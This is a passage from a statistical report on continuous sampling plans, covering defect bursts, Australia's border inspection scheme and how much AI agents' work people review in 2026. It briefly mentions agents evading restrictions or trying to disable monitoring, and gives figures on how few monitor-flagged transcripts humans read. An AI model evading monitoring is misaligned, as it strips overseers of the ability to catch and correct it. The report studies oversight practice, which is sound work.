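A limit on the average, even one for short runs, allows some runs to be much worse than others. A company that delivers a single project may care more about the chance that this project contains too many defects than about the average over many projects. A probability limit gives a defect level that a run has only a small, stated probability of exceeding.

Hall and Hassan (1981), in *On the Cumulative Distribution of Outgoing Quality*, designed lot-sampling plans that set an upper bound on the defects in an outgoing lot. The bound holds with at least a specified probability, whatever the average quality of the process. McShane and Turnbull (1991) derived probability limits for the released defects and the fraction inspected under Dodge's plan. Hryniewicz notes that their results also apply when successive inspection outcomes depend on each other.

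The table compares the two kinds of limit for the running plan at a 4.1% error rate. The last column uses a normal approximation, which is least accurate for the shortest run (own calculation).

| Tasks in the run | Average share released as defects | Share exceeded by about one run in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (two weeks) | 1.91% | 3.3% |
| 5,000 (ten weeks) | 2.11% | 2.7% |
| 26,000 (a year) | 2.15% | 2.4% |

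The average is lowest for the shortest run, but that run also has the fewest cycles over which chance variation can even out. A plan that works exactly as designed can therefore have a fortnight with 3% defects in the released work. A manager who treats 2.16% as a limit for every fortnight will sometimes blame the reviewer for results that are due to chance.

A simpler probability limit applies to a single cycle. During the sampling phase, the reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of catching each defective task, so the probability that at least k defects get out before she catches one is 0.9ᵏ. In just under 5% of cycles, 29 or more defects get out, although the average is 9. With f = 27.5%, the corresponding threshold is 10 instead of 29 (own calculation). This limit depends only on f, and it holds even if the error rate varies or defects are not independent, provided that the reviewer decides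 at random, task by task, what to check.

McShane and Turnbull also published a FORTRAN program that does such calculations for complete runs. For a given i and f, it finds the highest average and the highest percentiles of outgoing quality. It can also use inspection data to compute intervals for the incoming and outgoing error rates. They meant it to help users select a plan, as a supplement to the tables in MIL-STD-1235B, an earlier version of the military standard.

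### A model for bursts of defects

The assumption that defects occur independently is harder to defend than the assumption of an endless run. Sampath Kumar (1983), in *Note on MIL-STD-1235 (ORD) Continuous Sampling Procedures for Markov-Dependent Processes*, cites Broadbent's 1958 report that a machine making glass bottles from a single mould produced good and defective bottles in runs. Sampath Kumar wanted a model between full statistical control and the worst case for Dodge's plan, which is 15% released defects for the running plan.

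He used a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance that a unit is defective depends only on whether the unit before it was. A defect follows a good unit with probability a and another defect with probability b. If b is larger than a, defects cluster. A burst of consecutive defects has an average length of 1/(1 − b), a stretch of good units has an average length of 1/a, and the long-run error rate is

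p = a/(a + 1 − b).

Suppose a = 1/90 and b = 0.9. The agent then averages 90 good tasks in a row followed by 10 defective ones, so its error rate is 10%. The difference b − a, here about 0.89, is the serial correlation, which measures how strongly the quality of one task predicts the quality of the next. It is zero if defects are independent.

The AOQ follows from the average length of a cycle, as before. Let T be the average number of tasks the reviewer checks after a defect until she has seen i clean ones in a row. The next task is defective with probability b, and she then has to start over. Otherwise it is clean, and she needs another i − 1 clean tasks. They all turn out clean with probability s = (1 − a)^(i−1). She checks (1 − s)/a of them on average before she either finishes or finds a defect, and she starts over with probability 1 − s. Hence

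T = 1 + b·T + (1 − b)·[(1 − s)/a + (1 − s)·T],

which gives

T = [1 + (1 − b)·(1 − s)/a]/[(1 − b)·s].

The sampling phase begins right after a clean task, so the first defect comes after 1/a tasks on average. The reviewer lets 1/f − 1 defects through before she catches one, and defects are on average 1/p tasks apart. The phase therefore lasts 1/a + (1/f − 1)/p tasks, and

AOQ = (1/f − 1)/(T + 1/a + (1/f − 1)/p).

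If b equals a, the previous task makes no difference and p = a. Then T becomes (1 − qⁱ)/(p·qⁱ), the sampling phase lasts 1/(f·p) tasks, and the result is Dodge's formula.

### What bursts do to the running plan

The table gives the AOQ of the running plan for independent defects and for two average burst lengths (own calculation).

| Error rate p | Independent defects | Bursts averaging 2 | Bursts averaging 10 |
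|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.84% | 0.78% | 0.46% |
| 2% | 1.53% | 1.46% | 0.90% |
| 5% | 2.05% | 2.75% | 2.05% |
| 10% | 0.44% | 2.15% | 3.42% |
| 20% | under 0.01% | 0.13% | 4.13% |
| Highest AOQ | 2.16% at p = 4.1% | 2.9% at p = 6.4% | 4.2% at p = 18% |

Bursts averaging ten defects nearly double the limit because they leave longer clean stretches between them, which makes it easier for a bad agent to qualify for sampling. If an agent has a 10% defect rate and its defects are independent, it has a 0.5% chance of completing a given run of 50 tasks without a defect, and screening lasts for 1,930 tasks on average. If its defects come in bursts averaging ten, the chance is 52% and screening lasts for 83 tasks on average. The reviewer then checks only 38% of the agent's work instead of 96%.

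For a good agent, clustering has the opposite effect. At an error rate of 2%, bursts averaging ten reduce the released defects from 1.53% to 0.90%. Bursts are rare at that rate, and when the reviewer finds a defect, she returns to screening and catches the rest of the burst. If defects were independent, the tasks she screened after finding one would be no worse than the others. Although clustering breaks the plan's guarantee, it makes each review more useful. At the 10% error rate, the plan releases 3.4% defects, while checking a random 38% of the tasks, the same number as under the plan, would release 6.2% (own calculation).

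It also invalidates the shortcut AOQ = p·(1 − AFI), which assumes that skipped tasks have the same error rate as the rest. In this example their error rate is 5.6%, not 10%, so the shortcut would give nearly twice the true figure for released defects.

The regular pattern of 100 good tasks and 10 bad ones gets 5.3% defects past the running plan, but random lengths with the same averages get only 3.2% past it (own calculation). In the random case, about two in five clean stretches are shorter than 50 tasks, and after those the reviewer is still checking every task when the next burst begins.

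Very long bursts are also less harmful. In the running plan, the limit peaks at about 4.2% for bursts averaging 13 tasks, then falls to 3.4% for bursts of 50 and 2.6% for bursts of 100 (own calculation). About 9 defects get through before the reviewer notices a burst, however long it is, and she catches nearly all the rest.

The limit can still be exceeded when the plan starts in full inspection. In the worst case for bursts of ten, the share of defects released over the first 500 tasks is more than 3.5% (own calculation). *The average outgoing quality of CSP's for Markov-dependent production processes* (1989) studied short runs and dependence together for a class of continuous plans. It likewise found that the long-run limits calculated under statistical control differ significantly from those for short, dependent runs.

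### The published limits

Sampath Kumar's own example inspects every seventh unit after 43 clean ones in a row. If the inspector removes defective units without replacing them, the AOQL is 2.09% for independent defects and 2.65% at a serial correlation of 0.74. Sampath Kumar and Shanmugasundaram (1991), in *Renewal Theory Applications to Continuous Inspection of Markovian Production Processes*, assume that she replaces them, which lowers the two AOQLs to 2.04% and 2.42%. Whether a reviewer has failed tasks redone or drops them hardly matters when defects are independent. It matters more when they cluster, because the worst error rate is then much higher, and dropping that many tasks noticeably shrinks the output.

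To keep a limit of 1% with a sampling fraction of one in ten, Sampath Kumar and Shanmugasundaram require 109 clean units in a row if defects are independent and 142 if the serial correlation is 0.5. They also confirm that a correlation very close to 1 does not raise the limit. With a clearance number of 89 and one unit in seven inspected, the limit is 1.00% for independent defects, 1.22% at a correlation of 0.74, and under 0.01% at a correlation of 0.9999.

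Sampath Kumar and Rajarshi (1987), in *Continuous sampling plans for markov‐dependent production processes*, show that the AOQL is lower when the correlation is negative, meaning that a defect makes the next unit less likely to be defective. Dodge's limit is then safe, but this probably doesn't help a company whose agent keeps repeating a mistake.

Sampath Kumar preferred Dodge's plan to a plan with two levels of sampling because Dodge's had a lower limit at every correlation he tried. But he gave both plans the same i and f, and the two-level plan then has a higher limit even when defects are independent, so his comparison doesn't show that clustering harms multi-level plans more. To show that, he needed to compare plans with equal limits for independent defects.

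### Spacing the checks

These published limits apply to an inspector who checks every kth unit during the sampling phase, whereas the table for the running plan assumes a separate random decision about each task. When defects cluster, checking every tenth task instead lowers the highest AOQ from 2.9% to 2.7% for bursts averaging two tasks, and from 4.2% to 2.8% for bursts averaging ten (own calculation). A reviewer who checks every tenth task always checks one task in a burst of ten, but if she decides randomly for each task, she skips all ten 35% of the time.

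Regular checks can coincide with a pattern in the work, so an obvious compromise would be to draw one task at random from each block of ten. Sampath Kumar and Shanmugasundaram considered this mathematically intractable under their model, but a company could now estimate the method's limit by simulation.

### Choosing a plan that tolerates bursts

Two of the papers give different advice about which plans are robust. Sampath Kumar and Rajarshi say that a small departure from independence makes little difference if the clearance number is small and the sampling fraction is large. Sampath Kumar and Shanmugasundaram also recommend a large sampling fraction, but with a large clearance number. The table compares the three plans that share an AOQL of 2.16%, with a separate random decision about each task (own calculation).

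| i | f | Highest AOQ, bursts averaging 2 | Highest AOQ, bursts averaging 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 10% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 1.84% | 3.3% | 7.2% |

The papers agree on the sampling fraction, which makes a larger difference here than the length of the clearance run. A longer clearance run does not make up for checking only one task in 54, because a burst of ten defective tasks will usually pass before the reviewer checks any of them.

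The company can restore the 2.16% limit for bursts of ten by either raising the running plan's clearance number from 50 to about 107 or doubling its sampling fraction to one in five, leaving the other number unchanged. If the agent's error rate is 1%, with the same bursts, the reviewer must check 16% of the tasks with the longer clearance run and 23% with the larger fraction. But with the larger fraction, an average of 4 defects get out before she notices trouble, instead of 9 (own calculation). The longer clearance run suits a company that cares mainly about the average defect rate, while one that worries about many defects getting out in a short time has reason to do the extra checks.

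To make this choice, the company has to know how strongly defects cluster. Sampath Kumar recommends a statistical test for independence before choosing a plan, and Sampath Kumar and Rajarshi give methods for estimating the correlation. The reviewer can get a rough idea from her own records, because she already checks the task after each defect she finds in the sampling phase. If the error rate is 10% and defects are independent, about 2 of 20 such tasks will be defective, but if bursts of defects average ten tasks, about 18 will be. She learns much less from the sampled tasks alone, because she usually skips the tasks next to them.

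The Markov chain is still a simplification, because it makes a burst as likely to end after its second defect as after its fiftieth, whereas a broken tool may stay broken until someone repairs it. Defects also don't cluster in every stream. Decrouez and Robinson cite a comparison of three models for border inspection data: independent failures at a constant rate, a Markov chain, and a hidden Markov model, in which the failure rate depends on an unobserved state. The model with independent failures described the incoming goods reasonably well.

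## Continuous sampling at Australia's border

Decrouez and Robinson studied border inspection because Australia's agriculture department uses continuous sampling plans to decide which imported goods to check. The department's scheme has run since 2013, according to *Inspection efficiency*, an overview by the Centre of Excellence for Biosecurity Risk Analysis (CEBRA), which helped to develop the scheme. Imports resemble agent tasks more closely than identical factory parts do, because consignments differ from one another. The people who send them also know that officers inspect the goods, and they can change their behaviour in response.

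### How the scheme works

The rules are the same as Dodge's but use different terms, as the Department of Agriculture's *Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)* explains. The unit is a line, or one entry in a consignment. The clearance number i, which is how many inspections in a row an importer has to pass, is called the "census number", and the sampling fraction f is called the "monitoring fraction". A computer system selects the lines at random, and a failed line returns the importer to 100% inspection.

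The system decides about each line separately, so importers can't work out from earlier inspections which line it will pick next. With a monitoring fraction of 20%, there is a 33% chance that officers inspect none of the lines in a five-line consignment (own calculation).

The department sets both numbers for each import pathway, such as dried apricots or fresh cherries from the United States, according to biosecurity risk, and reviews them regularly. An importer who is new to a pathway starts with full inspection.

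The Department of Agriculture (DAFF) is still expanding the scheme. In June 2026 it added soaps, some cosmetics, and squid and related animals caught by certain methods (*83-2026*, 2026). In August it added treated fresh garlic, pomegranate seeds from India and bulgur wheat (*New plant commodities incorporated onto the Compliance-Based Intervention Scheme (CBIS)*, 2026). CEBRA quotes a department official who credits the scheme with saving importers $1.8 million since 2013. CEBRA judged the plans unsuitable for exports, where the importing country specifies the inspection standard.

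### Papers and goods

On some pathways, including those for tea bags and many medicines, officers check documents instead of goods. The department can release some lines from an importer with a good record without assessing the documents. A missing or expired document counts as a failure and brings back full checking.

On pathways where officers inspect the goods, they still assess the documents for lines that the system doesn't select. The results of these assessments also used to count towards the importer's inspection history on five animal-product pathways, including feathers, hides and dried prawns. The Department of Agriculture's *82-2026* (2026) ended this from 30 June 2026. The department said that using only inspection results to set inspection rates would make the rates more accurate and bring them closer to the continuous sampling plans behind the scheme.

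Mixing document checks with inspection records can distort a plan in both directions. An importer of clean hides could be sent back to full inspection because a certificate is missing, and a correct certificate could count as a clean inspection of hides that nobody has looked at. Suppose a plan samples one line in ten and ends an alert after 50 clean inspections. The alert should last about 500 lines, but it would end after 50 if document checks on the other nine lines in every ten also counted. A company would make the same mistake if it counted an agent's passing automated tests as clean human reviews.

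### What inspectors find

Inspectors once had to check every consignment of imported plant products. *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?* (Lane, Arthur and colleagues, 2017) reports that over four years inspectors checked 4,623 consignments of cashews and found pests or other risk material in 59, or about one detection per 78 inspections. Kiwi fruit had a contamination rate of 55.8%, or about one detection per two inspections.

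The running plan (i = 50, f = 1/10) would have kept kiwi fruit under full inspection. For cashews, it would have reduced the 4,623 inspections to about 806, but inspectors would have found only about 10 of the 59 contaminated consignments. The cashew figures are this report's own calculation, which treats all cashews as one stream with a steady contamination rate, so the number of inspections per detection stays at 78. Missing the other 49 or so is easier to accept because the material found in cashews posed a very low risk.

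The department used CSP-3, which adds an alert phase and four extra checks, for cashews, dried apricots, raisins and other low-risk goods. Lane and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that inspectors missed less contamination and needed fewer inspections per detection with CSP-3 than with random sampling. No plan could reduce the number of inspections per detection under statistical control, so a likely reason for the reduction is that some importers or suppliers have higher contamination rates than others.

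Suppose two importers bring in equal numbers of consignments, with defect rates of 0.5% and 10%. If each importer has its own continuous sampling plan, inspectors check 54% of all consignments and find a defect about every 11 inspections, and 0.44% of all consignments are released with a defect. If inspectors instead check a random 54%, they find a defect about every 19 inspections, and 2.4% are released with a defect (own calculation). The separate plans do better because they shift inspections to the importer with more defects.

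This makes it important to decide whose history to count. Lane and colleagues analysed about 48,300 inspections of imported fruit from 2007 to 2011, covering 3,150 importers and 3,655 suppliers, to see whether minor failures help predict regulated pests, which the department most wants to stop. Consignments with faulty papers or unregulated pests were much more likely to contain a regulated pest.

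They then ranked risks by one year's failures and checked the ranking against the next year's inspections. They measured the chance that a ranking places a contaminated case above a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Rankings based on regulated pests scored 90% to 94%, and those based on administrative failures scored 74% to 82%. Much of this accuracy probably reflects lasting differences between types of fruit, since the results varied considerably when the researchers compared suppliers of the same type.

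In a fuller statistical model, the supplier, the type of goods and the combination of the two were the most informative variables. Once the model included these and the year, adding the previous year's failure rates of any kind did not improve it. The suppliers with the highest estimated risk sold several types of fruit and had high contamination rates across them.

These results support a separate count for each supplier where the supplier is the source of the problem. The department now does this for fresh stone fruit and cherries from the United States. The results also fit the department's decision to stop counting document checks, since paperwork history was the weakest of the three predictors of pests. However, the researchers assumed that inspectors had found all significant contamination, so a supplier whose pests are hard to see would look safer than it is.

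### When importers know the rule

Importers bear the costs of inspection and can choose their suppliers, so Dodge's plan gives them a reason to choose reliable ones. Under the running plan, an importer whose supplier has an error rate of 5% has 59% of lines inspected in the long run. Switching to a supplier with an error rate of 1% reduces this to 16%. If officers always checked a fixed fraction of lines, a better supplier would save the importer only the cost of failed inspections.

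The plan also tempts importers to use a careful supplier until they reach the sampling phase and a cheaper one afterwards. They can tell when they have reached it because they receive a different notice when the department doesn't select a line. An adversary would use the same strategy to push the running plan's released error rate towards its unrestricted limit of 15%.

The threat of a return to full inspection works against this. If an importer sends a defective line during the sampling phase, officers inspect it with probability f. They then inspect at least the next i lines in full instead of a fraction f of them. If those lines are all clean, one defective line leads on average to

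f·(1 − f)·i

extra inspections. For the running plan this is 4.5. For the two other plans with the same average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) of 2.16%, it is 5.0 with i = 25 and f = 27.5%, but only 1.8 with i = 100 and f = 1.84% (own calculation). The importer also risks the cost of treating or losing the goods. A very small sampling fraction therefore weakens the deterrent as well as the protection against sudden trouble.

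*Testing Compliance-Based Inspection Protocols (CEBRA Project 1404C)* (Rossiter, Leibbrandt and colleagues, 2018) reports economic experiments, run in a computer laboratory, on how people respond to such rules. University students played importers and repeatedly chose a supplier, while software played the regulator. The researchers varied the inspection rule, the costs of inspection and of failing it, how much the students knew about the rule, and the feedback they received. They also let some students choose their rule from a short list, and studied whether understanding the rule affected students' choices.

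Hester, one of the researchers, reported in slides on the experiments that students may choose suppliers equally well under CSP-1 and CSP-3, and that importers may understand CSP-1 better. Students who had more information about the rule seemed to choose suppliers with a lower biosecurity risk, and feedback on their performance also appeared to matter. The experiments therefore give no behavioural reason to prefer CSP-3, the more complicated plan, and suggest that a regulator should explain its rule rather than keep it secret.

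These conclusions are tentative, and students in a laboratory have no contracts or long-standing suppliers to consider. The department still acted on the conclusions and began sending importers written reports on their performance.

*Testing incentive-based drivers for importer compliance*, by Rossiter, Mody and colleagues, evaluated a later field trial on two import pathways, peat and selected vegetable seeds, which ran from August 2016 to December 2017. Importers on both pathways could qualify for fewer inspections under a version of CSP-1, and seed importers also received reports on their own inspection record. The researchers interviewed importers, customs brokers and department staff, and compared import records from the trial with records from just before it.

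They found little evidence that anyone changed their behaviour. Importers did save a sizeable amount each time they avoided an inspection, mostly on storage, transport and administration rather than fees. The seed importers found their first report useful and the later ones less so.

The trial was a weak test of whether incentives work. It had no randomly chosen control group, because Australian law allowed the department to treat importers differently only on grounds of biosecurity risk. The researchers had also deliberately picked pathways with little contamination, where importers and their suppliers already had controls in place. And the trial was temporary, so companies had little reason to change suppliers or production methods.

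Far fewer consignments avoided inspection than the researchers had expected. They attribute this largely to some officers' trouble accessing the necessary technology and to breakdowns in communication between policy staff, operational staff and importers. In the trial, assessment staff relied on a dashboard to see whether a line needed inspection. In the scheme's automated form, the import system issues the instruction. A company that adopts a sampling plan for agent tasks would benefit from building the switching rules into its review queue, so that reviewers don't have to look up which phase they are in.

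The incentives may not apply to AI agents. An agent doesn't pay for its own reviews, so the closest counterpart to the importer is the team or outside company that supplies the agent and could improve it.

### Why the plain error rate is biased

The department also wants to know each pathway's error rate, for instance to decide whether a plan is still suitable. Decrouez and Robinson showed that the obvious estimate, the number of defects found divided by the number of units inspected, is biased when computed at the end of a cycle, because the inspection results determine when a cycle ends.

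Suppose a reviewer using the running plan sees 50 clean tasks and then finds a defect in the first task she samples. She has found 1 defect in 51 checks, a rate of 2.0%. In another cycle, she sees 50 clean tasks and finds a defect in the 200th task she samples, which gives 1 in 250, or 0.4%. The average of the two rates is 1.2%, but she has found 2 defects in 301 checks, or 0.7%. The average is higher because it gives the short cycle as much weight as the long one.

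If she computes the rate at the end of screening instead, it tends to be too low, because the last 50 checks are clean by definition.

For CSP-1, the bias of the plain rate after m complete cycles is approximately

B = p·qⁱ·(q − i·p)/m.

The true p is unknown, so the reviewer puts the plain rate into the formula and subtracts the result from that rate. Decrouez and Robinson give an example with i = 5, in which inspectors find 2 defects in 23 checks over two cycles. The plain rate is 2/23, or 8.7%. The formula gives a bias of 1.3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 7.4%.

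The correction can change a decision. If the reviewer sees 50 clean tasks and then finds a defect in the 50th sampled task, the plain rate is 1 in 100, or 1%. The corrected rate is 0.70% (own calculation). In the earlier cost example, review was worth its cost only above a rate of 0.83%, so a reviewer would check every task based on the plain rate but none based on the corrected rate.

Decrouez and Robinson simulated 10,000 cycles for each of several error rates, using a clearance number of 50, as in the running plan. The sampling fraction doesn't affect the estimate, which uses only inspected units. The table gives the average estimates after one screening phase and after one full cycle.

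| True error rate | Plain, after screening | Corrected, after screening | Plain, after a full cycle | Corrected, after a full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.13% |
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 0.48% | 0.77% | 0.55% |
| 1% | 0.71% | 0.95% | 1.22% | 1.05% |
| 5% | 4.15% | 4.80% | 4.38% | 4.83% |

After a full cycle, the plain rate overstates low error rates and understates high ones. By the formula, the switch happens at an error rate of 1/(i + 1), which is about 2% for the running plan.

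The correction removes most of the bias, but the estimates remain uncertain. At a true error rate of 1%, corrected estimates from single cycles have a standard deviation of 0.88 percentage points, almost as large as the rate. A single cycle is therefore too little evidence for the decision in the cost example, whichever estimate the reviewer uses. Pooling cycles reduces both the bias and the uncertainty, and with ten cycles the bias is a tenth as large. If the error rate is constant and defects are independent, the reviewer can also avoid the bias by deciding in advance to compute the rate after a fixed number of checks, say 500, wherever she is in the cycle.

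The bias matters most when a pathway has few records. Decrouez and Robinson applied their correction to 557,607 records from a separate Australian scheme for imported food. The scheme divides goods into about 88,000 pathways, so each had an average of about 6 records over more than six years (own calculation). Among lower-risk foods, 11.7% of pathways had an estimated error rate of 2% or less before the correction and 37.1% after it. The researchers concluded that inspectors who rely on the uncorrected rate would often tighten their plans unnecessarily.

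With so few records, inspectors can't require 50 clean units in a row. Federal legislation set a clearance number of 5 and a sampling fraction of 5% for the lower-risk foods, which gives an AOQL of about 24% (own calculation). That limit has little practical use, so the scheme depends on most of this food already being sound. Dividing a stream by source directs inspections to the worst sources but leaves less history for each one.

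Decrouez and Robinson also tested their correction on error rates that varied slightly over time, and it worked about as well as before. They allowed for correlation between successive units, but set it so low (a coefficient of at most 0.0001) that the results don't show how well the correction handles long bursts of defects. A reviewer whose agent fails in bursts can't assume the correction works.

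### If inspectors miss contamination

ABARES, the department's research bureau, has since extended the mathematics behind these plans. In *Analytical distributions and statistics for managing import pathway risk* (2022), Barnes, Hood and Giannini derived full probability distributions for each part of a CSP-1 cycle, where Dodge had worked with averages. Their formulas give the chance that any contamination gets through, and the amount if some does. In the running plan, at least one defect gets through in 90% of cycles, and an average of 10 get through in those cycles (own calculation). With these two figures, a manager can see both how often defects get through and how many to expect when they do, which the overall average of 9 does not show.

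Barnes later did the same for CSP-2 and CSP-3. In February 2026 ABARES published *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans*, which presents new modelling methods for designing and monitoring such schemes. ABARES describes the methods as flexible, accurate and fast, and intends them for comparing the risks and costs of schemes in Australia and overseas.

The 2022 formulas also include the chance that an inspector misses a defect. Barnes and colleagues found that design principles based on perfect detection don't necessarily reduce risk when detection is imperfect. The running plan shows why. If the reviewer misses 3 in every 10 defects, the plan responds only to the defects she finds, so it behaves as if the error rate were 0.7·p. The average outgoing quality (AOQ) becomes

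AOQ = p·(1 − 0.7·A),

where A is the average fraction inspected at an error rate of 0.7·p. The table compares this reviewer with one who misses nothing (own calculation).

| Error rate p | AOQ if she misses nothing | AOQ if she misses 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| 20% | under 0.01% | 6.1% |

Missed defects make little difference when the agent is good. But because even full inspection lets through 30% of defects, the released error rate no longer falls when the agent gets worse. Dodge's 2.16% limit depends on that fall, so it no longer protects the company from a bad agent.

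Barnes and colleagues suggest making a plan more reliable by combining several constraints. A limit on the length of screening would help here, such as Murphy's 380 units for the running plan. At an error rate of 20%, this reviewer still finds a defect in about one task in seven, so she would almost never see 50 clean tasks in a row before reaching the limit. The company would then stop the agent and look for the cause, instead of relying on her to catch everything.

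## How AI agents' output is reviewed in 2026

Australia's border officers inspect imports that a computer selects at random under a published rule. People who supervise AI agents more often review work because an automated monitor has flagged it, it seems risky, or they happen to have time. Several reports from 2026 give figures for how much work supervisors check, but the figures measure different things.

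### Flagged cases and random samples

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's session) each week and that people read about 50 of them. Because the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the report estimates that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million a week, so people read at most one in a million. At OpenAI, the report estimates that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions reached human reviewers. IT Brief UK reports consistent figures for OpenAI, with about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of sessions over five months. Many of these alerts came from the company's deliberate tests.

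These reviewers look for misconduct, such as an agent evading its restrictions. Engineers may read the same agents' code when they merge it, so the figures don't measure the share of agent work that people check for ordinary mistakes.

They don't give an error rate either. If 10 of the 50 transcripts contain a real problem, that 20% is the rate among cases that monitors flagged and other AI systems then filtered. It gives no information about the 998 or 999 transcripts in every thousand that no monitor flagged.

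If reviewers instead drew 50 transcripts a week at random and found no defects for a year, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 0.12%, provided that it stayed constant (own calculation). The precision of this estimate depends on the number of transcripts checked and hardly at all on their share of the total. But a year of these checks would almost certainly miss misconduct that occurred in only one transcript in a million, such as an attempt to disable monitoring. A company therefore needs flags to catch rare, serious misconduct and random samples to measure the ordinary error rate.

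*CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in which each type of inspection has its own queue and denominator, so that nobody reports the result of a quick screening as a confirmed error rate. A reviewer who follows a continuous sampling plan should also keep flagged tasks separate from random checks. If a flag leads her to a defect, she can return to full review at once. But a flagged task can't replace one of her random checks, because the plan's formulas assume that every task has the same chance of selection.

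### Human review of code

People review a much larger share of code changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted to popular open-source repositories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI.

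| Study | Pull requests counted | Share with human review |
|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, no detected AI use | about 80% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged, detected AI use | typically 8 points lower |
| Bodkin and colleagues | From accounts that merged 300 or more in a quarter | under 30% |
| Duma and colleagues | All those by agents | 16% |
| Duma and colleagues | By agents, in repositories with both kinds of author | 30% |
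| Duma and colleagues | By people, in the same repositories | 31% |
| He and colleagues | All those at one company | fell from 89% to 68% |

Besides the 16% of agents' pull requests that had human review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents and 61% had no recorded review. However, in repositories that received work from both agents and people, human reviewers took part about equally often for each (own calculation from the study's counts). The low overall share of human review therefore probably reflects which repositories the agents worked in more than neglect of agents' work in particular. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also found that the average project merged similar shares without human review, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's.

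In the repositories with pull requests from both people and agents, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% of their comments on people's pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues found no difference in review rates between AI-assisted and other work when they weighted the results by contributor. But they found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the rest.

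At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew by half. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of merged changes that developers had to undo did not rise. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but acknowledge that this measure misses many defects.

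A continuous sampling plan also lowers the share of output that people review, but only after a run of clean results. At this company, review fell because there was more work than the reviewers could handle. Nothing in that process would bring full review back if the agents got worse.

### Proposals to borrow from factories

tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, an essay by Tian Pan from July 2026, proposes that teams inspect agent output as manufacturers inspect lots. A team would group similar work, such as a week's software updates from one workflow, and choose a tolerable error rate for each type. The essay suggests 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. The team would then check a random sample from each lot and review the whole lot if it found too many defects.

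The essay calls the match between factories and agents "almost embarrassingly direct". Some of the factory approach transfers well. The sample can grow much more slowly than the lot, for example from 50 items in a lot of 500 to 125 in a lot of 3,200. A team with a stated rule can also report how much it checked and what it found, which is impossible if people review whatever looks important.

However, a lot can pass review even if its error rate exceeds the tolerable rate, which manufacturers call the acceptance quality limit (AQL). Suppose a reviewer draws 50 tasks from a lot of 500 and passes the lot if at most one is defective. A lot with 1% errors passes 92% of the time, and one with 4% errors passes 39% of the time (own calculation). The AQL also differs from the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL).

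According to the essay, teams now merge most of their agents' changes as soon as automated tests pass. A continuous plan would interfere less with this habit than lot sampling, which holds back the whole lot.

Bodkin and colleagues propose random audits to check whether staff understand the AI research work they are responsible for. Auditors would pick pieces of work at random and ask the responsible staff to explain them without help from AI. If a quarter of all pieces would fail such an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Both figures assume that failures are independent. Nobody has yet piloted the audits at a leading AI company.

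A limited search of research preprints in late 2026 found no trial of Dodge's plan, or any other continuous sampling plan, on the output of AI agents. The closest work it found, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), sets statistical rules for when an agent may adopt changes to itself, which is a different problem. The case for continuous sampling of agent work therefore rests on calculation and experience with factories, clerical work and imports.

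### What to count as a unit

Before running CSP-1, a company has to choose whether to count actions, tasks or pull requests. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions per task, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, and one wrong action makes the task defective. Then 9.5% of tasks are defective. The table applies the example plan (i = 50, f = 1/10) to actions and to tasks (own calculation).

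| Unit | Share of units checked | Defective units released | Spoiled tasks released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 12.5% | 0.44% | about 8% |
| Task | 94% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

It usually makes more sense to count what somebody will use, such as a completed task or a pull request, than to count individual actions. A company that counts actions would see a very low error rate even if one in twelve of the tasks it delivered was defective. It would also count wrong steps that the agent noticed and reversed before finishing.

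The unit should also stay about the same size, because larger units make an agent's error rate rise even if its code is no worse. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the number of defects per line stayed the same, an error rate of 2% per pull request would rise to about 3.5%, and the running plan would check 39% of pull requests instead of 23% (own calculation).

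### Who gives the verdict

Existing records of which pull requests were merged or modified are an unreliable measure of an agent's error rate, because a maintainer may reject sound code that the project doesn't need or edit it for style. The rate also varies widely with the definition of a defect. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers of open-source projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and left 54.9% of the merged ones unmodified. The error rate is 16% if only unmerged pull requests count as defective, and 54% if modified ones count too (own calculation). In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) began with the hypothesis that merge outcomes alone are a poor guide to an agent's capability.

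An approval can be just as hard to interpret. In He and colleagues' study, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment. Some reviewers had presumably read a good change carefully and had nothing to add. But if a reviewer reads only 3 in 10 of the tasks she approves, an agent with a 10% error rate appears to have a 3% error rate. Under the running plan, 9% of the released output would then be defective instead of 0.44% (own calculation).

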